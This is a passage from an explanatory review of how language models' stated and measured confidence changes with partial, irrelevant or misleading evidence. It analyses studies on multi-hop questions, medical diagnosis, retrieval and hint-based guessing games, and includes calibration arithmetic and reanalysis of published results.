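Here δ is the change in confidence between two states minus the change in success, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of states. The first part measures whether the model is too confident about the question as a whole, and the second measures whether its confidence changes with the right evidence.

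For the five New Zealand states in the table, the total is 0.371, of which 0.262 comes from the first part and 0.109 from the second. Most of the error comes from the model being far too sure about a hard question. For the Senate states, the total is only 0.053, but 0.048 of it comes from the second part. The model's average confidence (0.13) was close to its average success (0.06), and nearly all the error came from becoming confident at the wrong moment. The Senate question is therefore the clearer example of partial evidence causing error, even though the model's confidence on it never rose above 0.50.

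### A diagnosis with almost no room to rise

The third case is medical and shows a different problem. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given only the patient's history, Qwen3.5-9B had a confidence of 0.96 and a success rate of 0.20. Adding either the physical examination or an X-ray raised confidence to 0.99 and the success rate to 0.40.

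The X-ray shows an obstruction low in the bowel, which has several possible causes. Only a biopsy that finds no nerve cells confirms the cause. When the model had the history, X-ray and biopsy, it answered correctly every time and its confidence reached 1.00.

The model's confidence was near the maximum from the start, so partial evidence hardly changed it. Success rose faster than confidence once the model had the X-ray. The case shows that a model can be nearly certain before it has the decisive test, but it barely supports the idea that each additional piece of evidence makes the model more confident.

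### Incomplete and irrelevant text

If any extra text raised confidence, irrelevant passages would raise it too. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. For incomplete evidence, they dropped about half the sentences from the supporting text. For irrelevant evidence, they used the supporting text for another question in the same dataset. The table averages their results over the two models and three datasets.

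| Confidence measure | No text | Irrelevant text | Incomplete text | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Token probability | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Incomplete text raised confidence in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and measure, and irrelevant text lowered it in 16. The drop with irrelevant text counts against the view that more text of any kind raises confidence. The order of the columns is consistent with confidence following the amount of relevant text.

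The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The rise in confidence with incomplete text had *p*-values between 0.082 and 0.085. The fall with irrelevant text had a *p*-value of 0.012 for token probability, but 0.059 for stated numbers and 0.366 for agreement. Much of the rise came from the word problems, and without them, incomplete text raised average confidence by only 0.04 to 0.06.

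More importantly, the models also became more accurate. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence rose from 0.851 to 0.928 with incomplete text, while its accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.77. Half of a supporting text may still contain the sentence that gives the answer, so "incomplete" text here isn't necessarily missing a hop. The result shows that relevant text raises confidence, but not that the increase is unjustified.

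Confidence and accuracy diverged more clearly when Kim and colleagues replaced the sentences of the supporting text with false ones. On word problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. On science and trivia, where the model could answer most questions from memory, false text slightly lowered its confidence. Text that looks relevant may therefore raise confidence most when the model has little relevant knowledge of its own.

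Topic alone doesn't seem to make text relevant. Kim and colleagues found that text about a different question in the same field moved the models' confidence further from its no-text level than irrelevant text from another field did, such as mathematical solutions given with science questions.

Retrieval systems also lose confidence when irrelevant text dilutes the evidence. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, turned questions into multiple choice and measured how many options a system had to keep to include the right one at roughly a target rate. More options mean less certainty. On DialFact, a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B kept an average of 2.55 options without retrieval and 2.05 with a simple retrieval system, while its accuracy rose from 47% to 72%. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each system had retrieved made most systems less accurate and less certain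 on DialFact and on a set of questions about a code repository. The extra documents made little difference on a programming dataset that the model already answered well from memory.

One result from Nguyen and colleagues doesn't fit the view that confidence simply rises with the amount of relevant text. For health questions that the model had got wrong from memory, retrieval improved accuracy but left the average number of options unchanged, so the useful text had not made the model more certain.

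### Hints that accumulate over a conversation

Evidence often arrives in stages, as when a user answers follow-up questions. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on guessing games in which each turn adds a hint. In one game, the model must name a city, and the hints might place it in Asia, then inland, then in the tropics. The model guesses after every hint, and its guesses don't affect the hints.

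To measure whether confidence climbs, they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

τ = (pairs in which confidence rose − pairs in which it fell) / all pairs

Four turns give six pairs, so if confidence rose in five and fell in one, τ is 0.67. A value of 1 means confidence rose in every pair, and 0 means there was no overall trend.

In the city game, the result depended heavily on how confidence was measured. One measure was the probability a model gave to "true" when asked whether the hints were sufficient to make the guess the only correct answer. With this measure, τ ranged from 0.51 to 0.84 across the models. With agreement between sampled answers, it ranged from only 0.03 to 0.36. Li and colleagues used a prompt that closely resembles the sufficiency question, so confidence on MuSiQue might also have risen less steadily with a different measure.

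Rising confidence isn't necessarily a mistake in this game, because every hint rules out some cities. On the sufficiency measure, Llama 3.1 70B had a τ of 0.82, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of only 5 percentage points across the stages of the game. When the model instead judged whether its guess was true, the average difference was 80 points.

The models' confidence could also have risen because the conversation was getting longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing a hint with an empty exchange, such as a question asking whether this is a valid hint and the answer "Yes". For Llama 3.1 70B, a real hint raised sufficiency confidence from 14% to 28%, while an empty one lowered it to 3%. But when Qwen2.5 72B was asked whether the guess was true, its confidence rose from 52% to 81% after a real hint and to 67% after an empty one. In a second game, where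 the model guessed an object from yes/no clues, empty hints tended to lower confidence that the guess was true. Length can therefore raise confidence, but not consistently enough to explain the general pattern.

The form of the evidence also mattered. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the same clues as a single summary instead of a conversation. Accuracy hardly changed, but Qwen2.5 7B's sufficiency confidence in the object game fell from 63% to 13%. If confidence depended only on how much relevant information the model had, the summary should have changed it little.

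They also tracked confidence in the correct answer, whether or not the model had guessed it, and found that it rose more steadily than confidence in the model's current guess. With sampled answers from Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, τ was 0.63 for the correct city and 0.03 for the current guess. Most guesses in that game were wrong, so at least by this measure, hints raised confidence in the correct city much more reliably than in wrong guesses.

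### When a rise in confidence is justified

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model receives documents. It assumes that the documents are accurate and don't contradict each other.

If the answer stays the same, uncertainty should fall when the documents support it, rise when they contradict it, and stay about level when they are unrelated. If the documents change the answer, uncertainty should fall when the change is from wrong to right and rise when it is from right to wrong. The existing measures tested, based on token probabilities or on differences between sampled answers, satisfied only two of these five rules and broke the other three in most cases.

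These rules leave out the most important case here, where the passages about Ada Renshaw relate to the question but neither support nor contradict "the River Harn". In one version of the test, which applies the rules without knowing the right answers, Soudani and colleagues use a classifier to label a document as supporting an answer, contradicting it or neither. They then merge "neither" with "supporting". The clock passages would therefore count as support for the River Harn, and a fall in uncertainty would look correct. This treats a lack of contradiction as evidence for the answer, which is the same mistake that the relevant-text account attributes to models.

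### Medical questions without a correct option

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and concluded that confidence is largely insensitive to the loss of clinical information. Neither of its experiments removed any clinical facts, so the study does not supply the missing test.

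In the first, they added increasingly strong warnings that details might be incomplete. The abstract describes accuracy as degrading, but the results show it barely changed. GPT-5 stayed between 82% and 84%. Stated confidence fell a little, most for GPT-4o mini, which dropped from 0.90 to 0.86. Since the facts were the same throughout, a small change is arguably the right response.

The second experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". This makes the question impossible to answer from the list, but the description of the patient or problem is as complete as before.

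| Model | Stated confidence with the correct option | Stated confidence without it | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% |

Average confidence fell for the three OpenAI models and rose for the two small open-weight ones. These averages include cases where a model correctly chose "insufficient information", so they don't measure confidence in wrong answers alone. But the share of questions on which GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence rose from 3% to 19%, mainly because many more of its answers were wrong. Tahermazandarani and colleagues show that models often pick a wrong option when no right one exists. The amount of relevant text stayed the same, so their results can't show whether confidence follows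 it.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the context from questions based on the US medical licensing exam and added an option saying that there wasn't enough information. Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, chose that option on 80 of 100 questions, although the prompt had pointed out that it was available. A model whose confidence followed the amount of relevant text would also decline to answer when most of the text was gone. A harder test removes only the finding that settles the diagnosis, as in the Hirschsprung case, where Qwen3.5-9B was 99% confident without the biopsy.

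## The view that partial evidence makes a guess look worthwhile

According to a third account of how models handle partial evidence, a wrong answer can be a reasonable guess. A relevant passage rules out some possible answers, which improves the odds of guessing correctly and leads the model to guess more often. Those guesses can still be wrong most of the time, so the model may make more errors and be more confident in each one. Training and testing make this worse if they reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

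On this account, a model's confidence in wrong answers can rise even when its confidence exactly matches its chances of being right. Lathkar's anchoring and the relevant-text view, by contrast, both describe a model whose confidence no longer matches those chances.

### Ten rivers, then three

Suppose a model that has been given no passages considers ten rivers equally likely to run through the birthplace of the Corrick Clock Company's founder. If the model is calibrated, it has 10% confidence in whichever river it picks. A passage then places the birthplace in a county with only three rivers. The model should now be 33% confident in its pick, and it will be wrong two times in three. The table shows what happens over 300 such questions.

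| Candidates left | Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Mean confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 30 | 270 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Confidence in wrong answers more than triples from the first row to the second, although the model is perfectly calibrated in both and gets 70 more questions right in the second. The Brier score also gets worse, because it depends only on confidence in the chosen answer, and "almost certainly wrong" is an easier forecast to get right than "one chance in three".

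The number of errors can also rise if the model can decline to answer. A model that answers only when it is at least 25% confident would decline all 300 questions with ten candidates left, but answer all 300 once the passage narrows the candidates to three. Its wrong answers would rise from zero to 200.

There is a limit to how much this argument can explain. A calibrated model is rarely wrong when its confidence is high, so its wrong answers come mostly from the lower end of its range. If *c* is the confidence in each answer, then for a calibrated model:

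mean confidence when wrong = mean of *c*(1 − *c*) / mean of (1 − *c*) ≤ mean of *c* = accuracy

A calibrated model's average confidence in its wrong answers can't exceed the share of its answers that are right. If a model's average does exceed that share, the model is miscalibrated, and narrowing can't be the whole explanation.

If this account is right, a fact should raise confidence to the extent that it narrows down the candidates, whether it comes first or last in the chain. Ada Renshaw's name rules out few rivers, but learning that Renshaw was born in Harnby leaves only those near one town. Confidence should also rise with each hint in the city-guessing game that Zhang and colleagues used.

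### The reward for guessing

Better odds make a guess worthwhile only if being right is worth the risk of being wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that marking scheme, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. They found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate such a reply below a fair answer that contains some made-up details.

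As a remedy, they propose telling the model in advance that each mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold, and that declining scores zero. The expected score for an answer given with confidence *c* is then:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer above the threshold and decline below it. The table applies the rule to the river guesses. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

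| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 10% confidence | Expected score at 33% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.33 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −1.67 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −5.67 |

With no penalty for errors, the model should guess with or without the passage, so the incentive alone doesn't explain why partial evidence would make it guess more. For the passage to change the decision, the model must act as though errors are penalized, and its threshold for answering must fall between its confidence before and after reading. Only the 0.25 threshold in the table does. Real models decline some questions, so their training presumably attaches some penalty to errors, but nobody has stated what it is.

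Exam-style marking could also affect how guesses sound. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn", because only the specific date can earn the point. Lathkar's wording-based measure would score the specific date as more confident even if the model gave it a low probability. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess can still earn the point when the search fails to find the answer. But Kalai and colleagues base their argument on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, and they did not train models under different penalties to see whether guessing changed.

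There is some direct evidence that training rewards answering. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave three specialist reward models pairs of responses to the same question and context, one answering and the other declining. When the context was insufficient, Skywork-Reward-8B preferred the response that declined in only 2% of about 50 pairs. Selene-1-Mini did so in 32%, and SFR-Judge in 50%, the rate expected by chance. A model trained with Skywork-Reward-8B would learn to answer almost regardless of the evidence.

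That preference depends on the training data. After further training on pairs that included correct refusals, an 8-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal in 78% of the insufficient cases, up from 30%.

### How often the models of 2024 guessed

Joren and colleagues measured how models behave when their context is insufficient. They first had people label whether the context was sufficient in 115 difficult question-context pairs. In many of these, the context was closely related to the question but did not answer it. The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of sufficient context and one worked example, but not the correct answers. Its labels matched the human ones for 93% of the pairs, so the team used it to label 500 questions each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA and 452 from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time.

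Adding retrieved text made the tested models decline to answer less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures include cases where the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, so part of the fall is what a good retrieval system should produce. The models, which also included Gemma 2 27B, all date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

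In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), Rashtchian and Juan, two of the same researchers, report a more alarming result. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the two percentages don't appear to cover the same questions. The first seems to include every question, and the second only those for which the search failed to find enough information, which are probably harder. The true effect of adding insufficient context could therefore be much smaller than 56 points.

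The hand-labelled set shows more clearly how models answer when the context is insufficient, but it has only 52 such questions and no comparison with answers given without any context.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 19% |
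| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 22% |

The last column can be read as a threshold. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a set of guesses gains points overall only if *t* is below the share that are right. GPT-4o's guesses would have gained points at any threshold up to 0.6. Gemini's would have lost points at any threshold above 0.19, so they were worthwhile only if the penalty for errors was very small.

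On the larger, automatically labelled sets, models did far better with insufficient context, and Joren and colleagues report that the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some of these questions were easy to guess. A model that knows nothing has an even chance of correctly answering a yes/no question, such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year, and nearly as good a chance of guessing which of two bands has more members. Other contexts supplied one part of a chain of facts, and the model had to infer or recall the rest. Models also correctly answered many questions that they had got wrong without any context, which supports the idea that incomplete evidence can improve a guess.

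Labelling errors probably account for some of the gap between the two sets of results. Gemini labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, although Joren and colleagues used the version of the dataset in which every question is meant to be answerable from its paragraphs. If many of those contexts were in fact sufficient, some of the successful "guesses" were ordinary answers based on the text.

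Joren and colleagues suggest that context of any kind may make a model more confident and so less likely to decline to answer. They didn't measure confidence in this comparison. A model that correctly estimated that the context had improved its odds of being right would also have declined less often.

### Naming the family but not the disease

Rayeed and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a clue that narrows the options. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats or which disease rules out its use. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". For 300 questions, the page about the drug named the correct disease. For 256, it named only the broader family of diseases, and for the other 300, it described the drug but mentioned neither.

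The facts in the three groups may differ in difficulty, so Rayeed and colleagues asked each question both with and without its page and compared the changes across groups. Their main analysis covers the 481 questions whose four wrong options were all closely related to the correct disease. The table averages the results for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Outcome | Change with a silent page (points) | Change with a family-only page (points) | Difference (points) |
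|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | +28.5 | +14.7 | −13.8 |
| Wrong | −18.8 | −11.0 | +7.7 |
| Right | −9.8 | −3.7 | +6.1 |

On average, models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often when the page named the family than when it did not (95% interval 7.5 to 20.3). The extra answers were wrong slightly more often than right. The interval for the rise in wrong answers is 1.2 to 14.0 points, while the interval for right answers just includes zero. Abstention fell by 22.1 points for OLMo 2 and 18.2 for Granite 3.1, but by only 1.1 for Qwen2.5, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

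The models declined more often and gave fewer wrong answers with family-only pages than when they answered from memory with no page. In this experiment, partial evidence did more harm than uninformative text but less than having no text.

To hold the facts constant, Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 pages that named the correct disease. One version replaced the disease's name with its family's name, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. For example, "used to treat familial hyperlipidemia" became "used to treat hyperlipidemia" in the first version and was deleted from the second. Compared with deleting the sentences, keeping the family name cut abstention by 17.4 points. Wrong answers rose by 5.1 points and right answers by 12.3.

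About 71% of the extra guesses in the edit test were right, so they would have gained points at most reasonable thresholds. In the main test, 44% were right, which gains points if errors carry no penalty but loses points if each error loses as much as a right answer gains. The edited pages came from facts that Wikipedia states outright, and Qwen2.5 7B could answer 65.7% of those from memory, compared with 39.6% of facts that Wikipedia gives only at family level. Whether the same clue prompts good guesses can therefore depend on how well known the fact is.

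The results fit the narrowing argument less well than they appear to. There were already only five options, all close relatives, so the family name should have ruled out few of them and often none. If a model answered based on its chance of being right, the family name would have given it little reason to answer more often.

One of their examples from ecology shows this. The page about the American painted lady, a butterfly, mentions that its larvae feed on pussytoes, plants of the genus *Antennaria*. The question asks for the species, but all five options are species of *Antennaria*, so the page gives no way to choose between them. All three models declined to answer without the page. When given the page, Qwen2.5 still declined, but OLMo 2 and Granite each picked a wrong species.

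Results from 833 ecology questions, where the wrong options were again all close relatives of the right answer, support the same conclusion. Models abstained 14.3 percentage points less often when pages named only the genus or family than when pages gave no such information. Wrong answers rose by 11.6 points and right answers by only 2.7. When models answered after reading pages that named only the genus or family, they were right 22% to 28% of the time, slightly above the 20% expected from random guessing.

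Family size seems to matter, as the narrowing argument predicts. Abstention fell by 17 to 18 points when the family on the page had up to 20 members, but by only 6.5 points, with an interval that includes zero, when it had more. Some of this may be real narrowing, because a small family can have too few members to fill the answer options, so the rest are more distant relatives that the family's name rules out. The rest of the effect may come from models reacting to how specific the family sounds, even when that doesn't help them choose among the options.

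The multiple-choice format may also encourage guessing, because it gives the models specific diseases to choose from, which a user's question normally would not. On 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact disease after reading a family-only page. Between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the family itself, such as "acute myeloid leukemia" for one of its subtypes, which is too coarse but not invented.

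In all these tests, the evidence is missing a detail rather than a whole hop. Ada Renshaw's name doesn't narrow the possible rivers to a short list the way a disease family narrows the possible diseases. The 13.8-point effect may therefore be larger or smaller when a whole hop is missing.

### Near misses in criminal law

Passages can lead a model to answer even when they supply no part of the chain. Franzone and colleagues took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they removed every passage from the part of the source book that contained the answer, then gave four open-weight models ten passages from the rest of the book. They told the models to answer using only those passages, so the right response was to decline.

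With ten random passages, the models declined to answer 95.0% of the time. When a search method chose passages that resembled the question, they declined 74.0% of the time with a method that matches words, and 73.8% and 76.8% with two that compare meanings. Unsupported attempts therefore rose from 5% of responses to between 23% and 26%. Each figure covers 400 responses, and four models acting as judges agreed almost perfectly on when a model had declined.

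A closely related passage might rule out some legal answers, which would fit the narrowing account, or it could equally just resemble the kind of text that contains an answer, which would fit the relevant-text view. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Franzone and colleagues didn't measure the models' confidence and don't report separately how often these unsupported answers were correct. A few attempts may also have been legitimate, since a passage from another part of the book could sometimes support an answer.

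### Confidence beyond the odds

The narrowing account can explain why models answer more often, make more errors and become moderately more confident. It could explain high confidence in wrong answers only if models were nearly always right when they guess, and the data from Rayeed and colleagues rule that out. The table shows models' answers after reading family-only pages. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen option.

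| Model | Medicine: share right | Medicine: mean confidence when wrong | Ecology: share right | Ecology: mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

For a calibrated model, confidence when wrong can't be higher than the share right. It is higher in all six cases, and in ecology it is more than twice as high. (Qwen2.5 gave only 18 answers in ecology, so its figures there are rough.)

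Narrowing explains the three-hop results from Li and colleagues even less well, since the average confidence was 0.71 and the success rate was 0.06. Their New Zealand question, with a confidence of 0.98 and no correct answer in ten attempts, is more striking but weaker evidence, because a calibrated model can be 98% confident on each of 50 questions and fail every attempt at one of them. The average is much harder to reconcile with calibration because it covers many questions.

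A defender of the account could reply that this confidence is the probability of choosing to answer instead of seeking more information. A model rewarded in training for answering might choose to answer even when it assigns its answer a low probability of being correct. That could explain part of the 0.71, though the prompt asked whether the information was sufficient to answer correctly. This reply explains less of the medical and ecological results, where the models had already chosen to answer and still put most of their probability on one wrong option.

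Training might also damage calibration itself. Kalai and colleagues note that models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning to show how later training can change this. If rewards for answering inflate a model's confidence, it could be far more confident in its wrong guesses than the odds justify. But that inflation would presumably also affect questions with no evidence, so it could explain general overconfidence but not why one more true passage would increase it.

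## Does confidence in wrong answers really rise?

The claim that partial evidence makes a model more confident in wrong answers can mean four things. Suppose a model gets a hundred questions like the one about the Corrick Clock Company, first with no facts and then with one fact each. With the added fact, it may answer more questions instead of declining. Its average confidence may rise across all answers, right and wrong. Its confidence may rise on the wrong answers specifically. Or it may be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so a reader who kept only its most confident answers would keep a larger share of the errors.

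Any of these can happen without the others. A useful fact lets a model answer more questions correctly, which can raise its average confidence without changing its confidence in any wrong answer. The ranking can also improve when confidence in wrong answers rises, if confidence in right answers rises faster.

| Claim | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers more often | Joren and colleagues, Franzone and colleagues, Rayeed and colleagues | Usually yes, but it depends on the comparison |
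| Average confidence rises | Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Usually yes, if the added text is true and relevant |
| Confidence in wrong answers rises | Xuan and colleagues | Yes with search, but with no record of which facts the search found |
| Wrong answers rank above right ones | Li and colleagues | No, when all amounts of evidence are pooled |

PHC, the measure behind Lathkar's account of anchoring, doesn't fit any of these rows. It is closest to the last one, but it ranks questions by whether a graph system did better, not by whether the answer was wrong.

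### More answers and higher average confidence

The first claim is well supported when partial evidence is compared with text that doesn't help. In the medical test by Rayeed and colleagues, models declined less often when a page named the right family of diseases than when it named neither the family nor the disease. But useless text can itself make models decline more often. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models refused more often when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, even on questions they knew well. Their accuracy fell and their confidence became more spread out. Partial evidence therefore seems to make models answer more often than useless text does, but not necessarily more often than no text.

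Average confidence usually rises too. Across 40 combinations of model, game and confidence measure in Zhang and colleagues' guessing games, a real hint raised average confidence in 31 and an empty exchange raised it in 14. These averages include both right and wrong guesses, but in the city game the models were right only 13% to 19% of the time, so most of the guesses in that game's averages were wrong.

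*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found lower confidence when information was missing. This doesn't contradict the other results, because a model can be less confident with two facts than with three and still be more confident with two than with none. The paper also found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.876, though this figure is rough because the model made few errors.

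Right answers also tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones in the tests by Li and colleagues. Before any extra training, the chance that a right answer on MuSiQue had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the model. Among the tenth of answers with the highest confidence, 55% were right and 45% were wrong. In the top half, 39% were right.

Those figures pool every evidence state, including those with all three supporting paragraphs. Much of the ranking could come from models being more confident with full evidence. Wrong answers might still rank above right ones in confidence within the partial states alone, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

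### Confidence in wrong answers alone

Xuan and colleagues tested the third claim most directly, but without a record of what the search found, we can't attribute the rise they saw to partial evidence.

Individual cases from Li and colleagues come closer to showing that confidence in wrong answers rises. On the New Zealand question, confidence climbed to 0.98 over evidence states in which every sampled answer was wrong, so right answers can't explain the rise. But this is only one question, among a few that the researchers chose as illustrations.

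Research on trivia questions suggests how confidence in wrong answers could rise. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce a score for whether it knows an answer. Among 1,149 questions on which all 16 sampled answers were wrong, the average score was 0.41 when the most common wrong answer made up less than a fifth of the samples, and 0.81 when it made up more than four fifths, though only 31 questions were in that top group. Anything that makes a model settle on one wrong answer might therefore raise its confidence, and a fact that points towards that answer could have this effect.

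The same researchers added short related texts that did not contain the correct answer to 1,460 questions. Related but incorrect sentences raised the average score by 0.173, to 0.772, while accuracy fell by 0.011, to 0.397.

That average covers right and wrong answers, but the right ones can't account for the whole rise. Even if every right answer had scored 1, the wrong ones would have averaged (0.772 − 0.397)/0.603, or 0.62. Without the sentences, the overall average was 0.60. Assuming wrong answers scored no higher than right ones, they averaged at most 0.60 then, so confidence in them rose by at least 0.02 and probably by much more.

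These sentences were incorrect, so the result concerns misleading text. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) similarly reports that misleading context can turn a right answer into a wrong one that the model gives with high certainty. Neither experiment shows what happens when every sentence is true and one link is missing.

### The rise from 0.613 to 0.656

Lathkar's injection experiment used true facts with a link missing. Sonnet's PHC was 0.613 with no added facts and 0.656 with one, but the published *p*-values don't show whether that rise is real.

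The published figures allow an approximate test, which is not part of Lathkar's paper. For an AUC of *A*, with *n*₁ questions labelled 1 and *n*₀ labelled 0, a standard formula for the squared standard error is:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₀ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

Here *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₀ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With 99 questions on which the graph system did better and 61 others, the standard error is 0.045 for the first value and 0.043 for the second. Each error is about as large as the rise between the two values.

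Both values come from the same 160 questions, which makes the difference more precise than two separate samples would. If *r* is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Lathkar doesn't report *r*, but the table shows how much depends on it.

| Correlation *r* | Standard error of the difference | Rise in standard errors | Two-sided *p*-value |
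|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.062 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 2.18 | 0.03 |

The rise reaches the 5% level only if the correlation is above about 0.88. A one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, would need about 0.82. (The group sizes appear to be right, because they closely reproduce Lathkar's published *p*-values if those are one-sided.)

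A correlation that high would mean that adding the fact barely changed how the questions ranked by confidence. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. If a fact turns some hedged answers into fluent guesses, it should change the ranking and lower the correlation.

PHC also varied between runs by twice the size of the spike from adding a fact. Lathkar reports a PHC of 0.702 for Sonnet's main run on these questions with no added facts. The answers from the injection experiment with no added facts, scored with the same confidence measure, gave 0.616. The simpler measure used for the headline result gave 0.613, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the 0.086 gap, and something else must have differed between the two runs.

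### Other measures and other models

Lathkar also scored the saved answers with a fuller measure than the simple one based on hedges and names. It is a weighted sum of hedging (0.30), specificity (0.25), phrases that suggest the model is struggling (0.20), coverage of the names in the question (0.15) and unusual length (0.10). The table shows PHC on the same 160 questions, always with retrieved passages.

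| Model | Confidence measure | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hedges and names | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fuller measure | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hedges and names | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fuller measure | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hedges and names | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
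| GPT-4o | Stated rating from 1 to 5 | 0.730 | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.577 |

Adding one fact raised PHC in only two of the six rows. Sonnet's score spikes on PHC but falls on the fuller measure, even though the answers are identical. Lathkar's explanation is that Sonnet has enough background knowledge to use the fact to reason correctly on some questions and to invent a convincing chain of reasoning on others. Its confidence then rises about equally in both groups, so the ranking of answers by confidence hardly changes.

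Haiku peaks at two facts on the simpler measure and at one on the fuller measure. Lathkar explains the two-fact peak by suggesting that a weaker model needs more support before it commits to a guess, and the one-fact peak by suggesting that a weaker model can't reason from a single fact and so goes straight from it to an invented answer. The first explanation implies that Haiku is harder to anchor than Sonnet and the second implies that it is easier, so together they could explain a peak in either place.

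Lathkar reports a spike at one fact in three of the four Claude rows, but the table shows it in two. A peak in the middle is also weak evidence, because if adding facts had no effect and the four values differed only by chance, one of the middle two would be the highest half the time.

Llama showed no spike, and Lathkar's explanation is that the model is too weak for one fact to anchor it. Llama's PHC of 0.616 was calculated with labels from Sonnet's answers, so it means that Llama was more confident on questions where the graph system had beaten Sonnet. When Lathkar used labels from Llama's own answers, on 32 questions, PHC was 0.438. The labels for Haiku also came from Sonnet's answers, so they don't show which of Haiku's answers were wrong.

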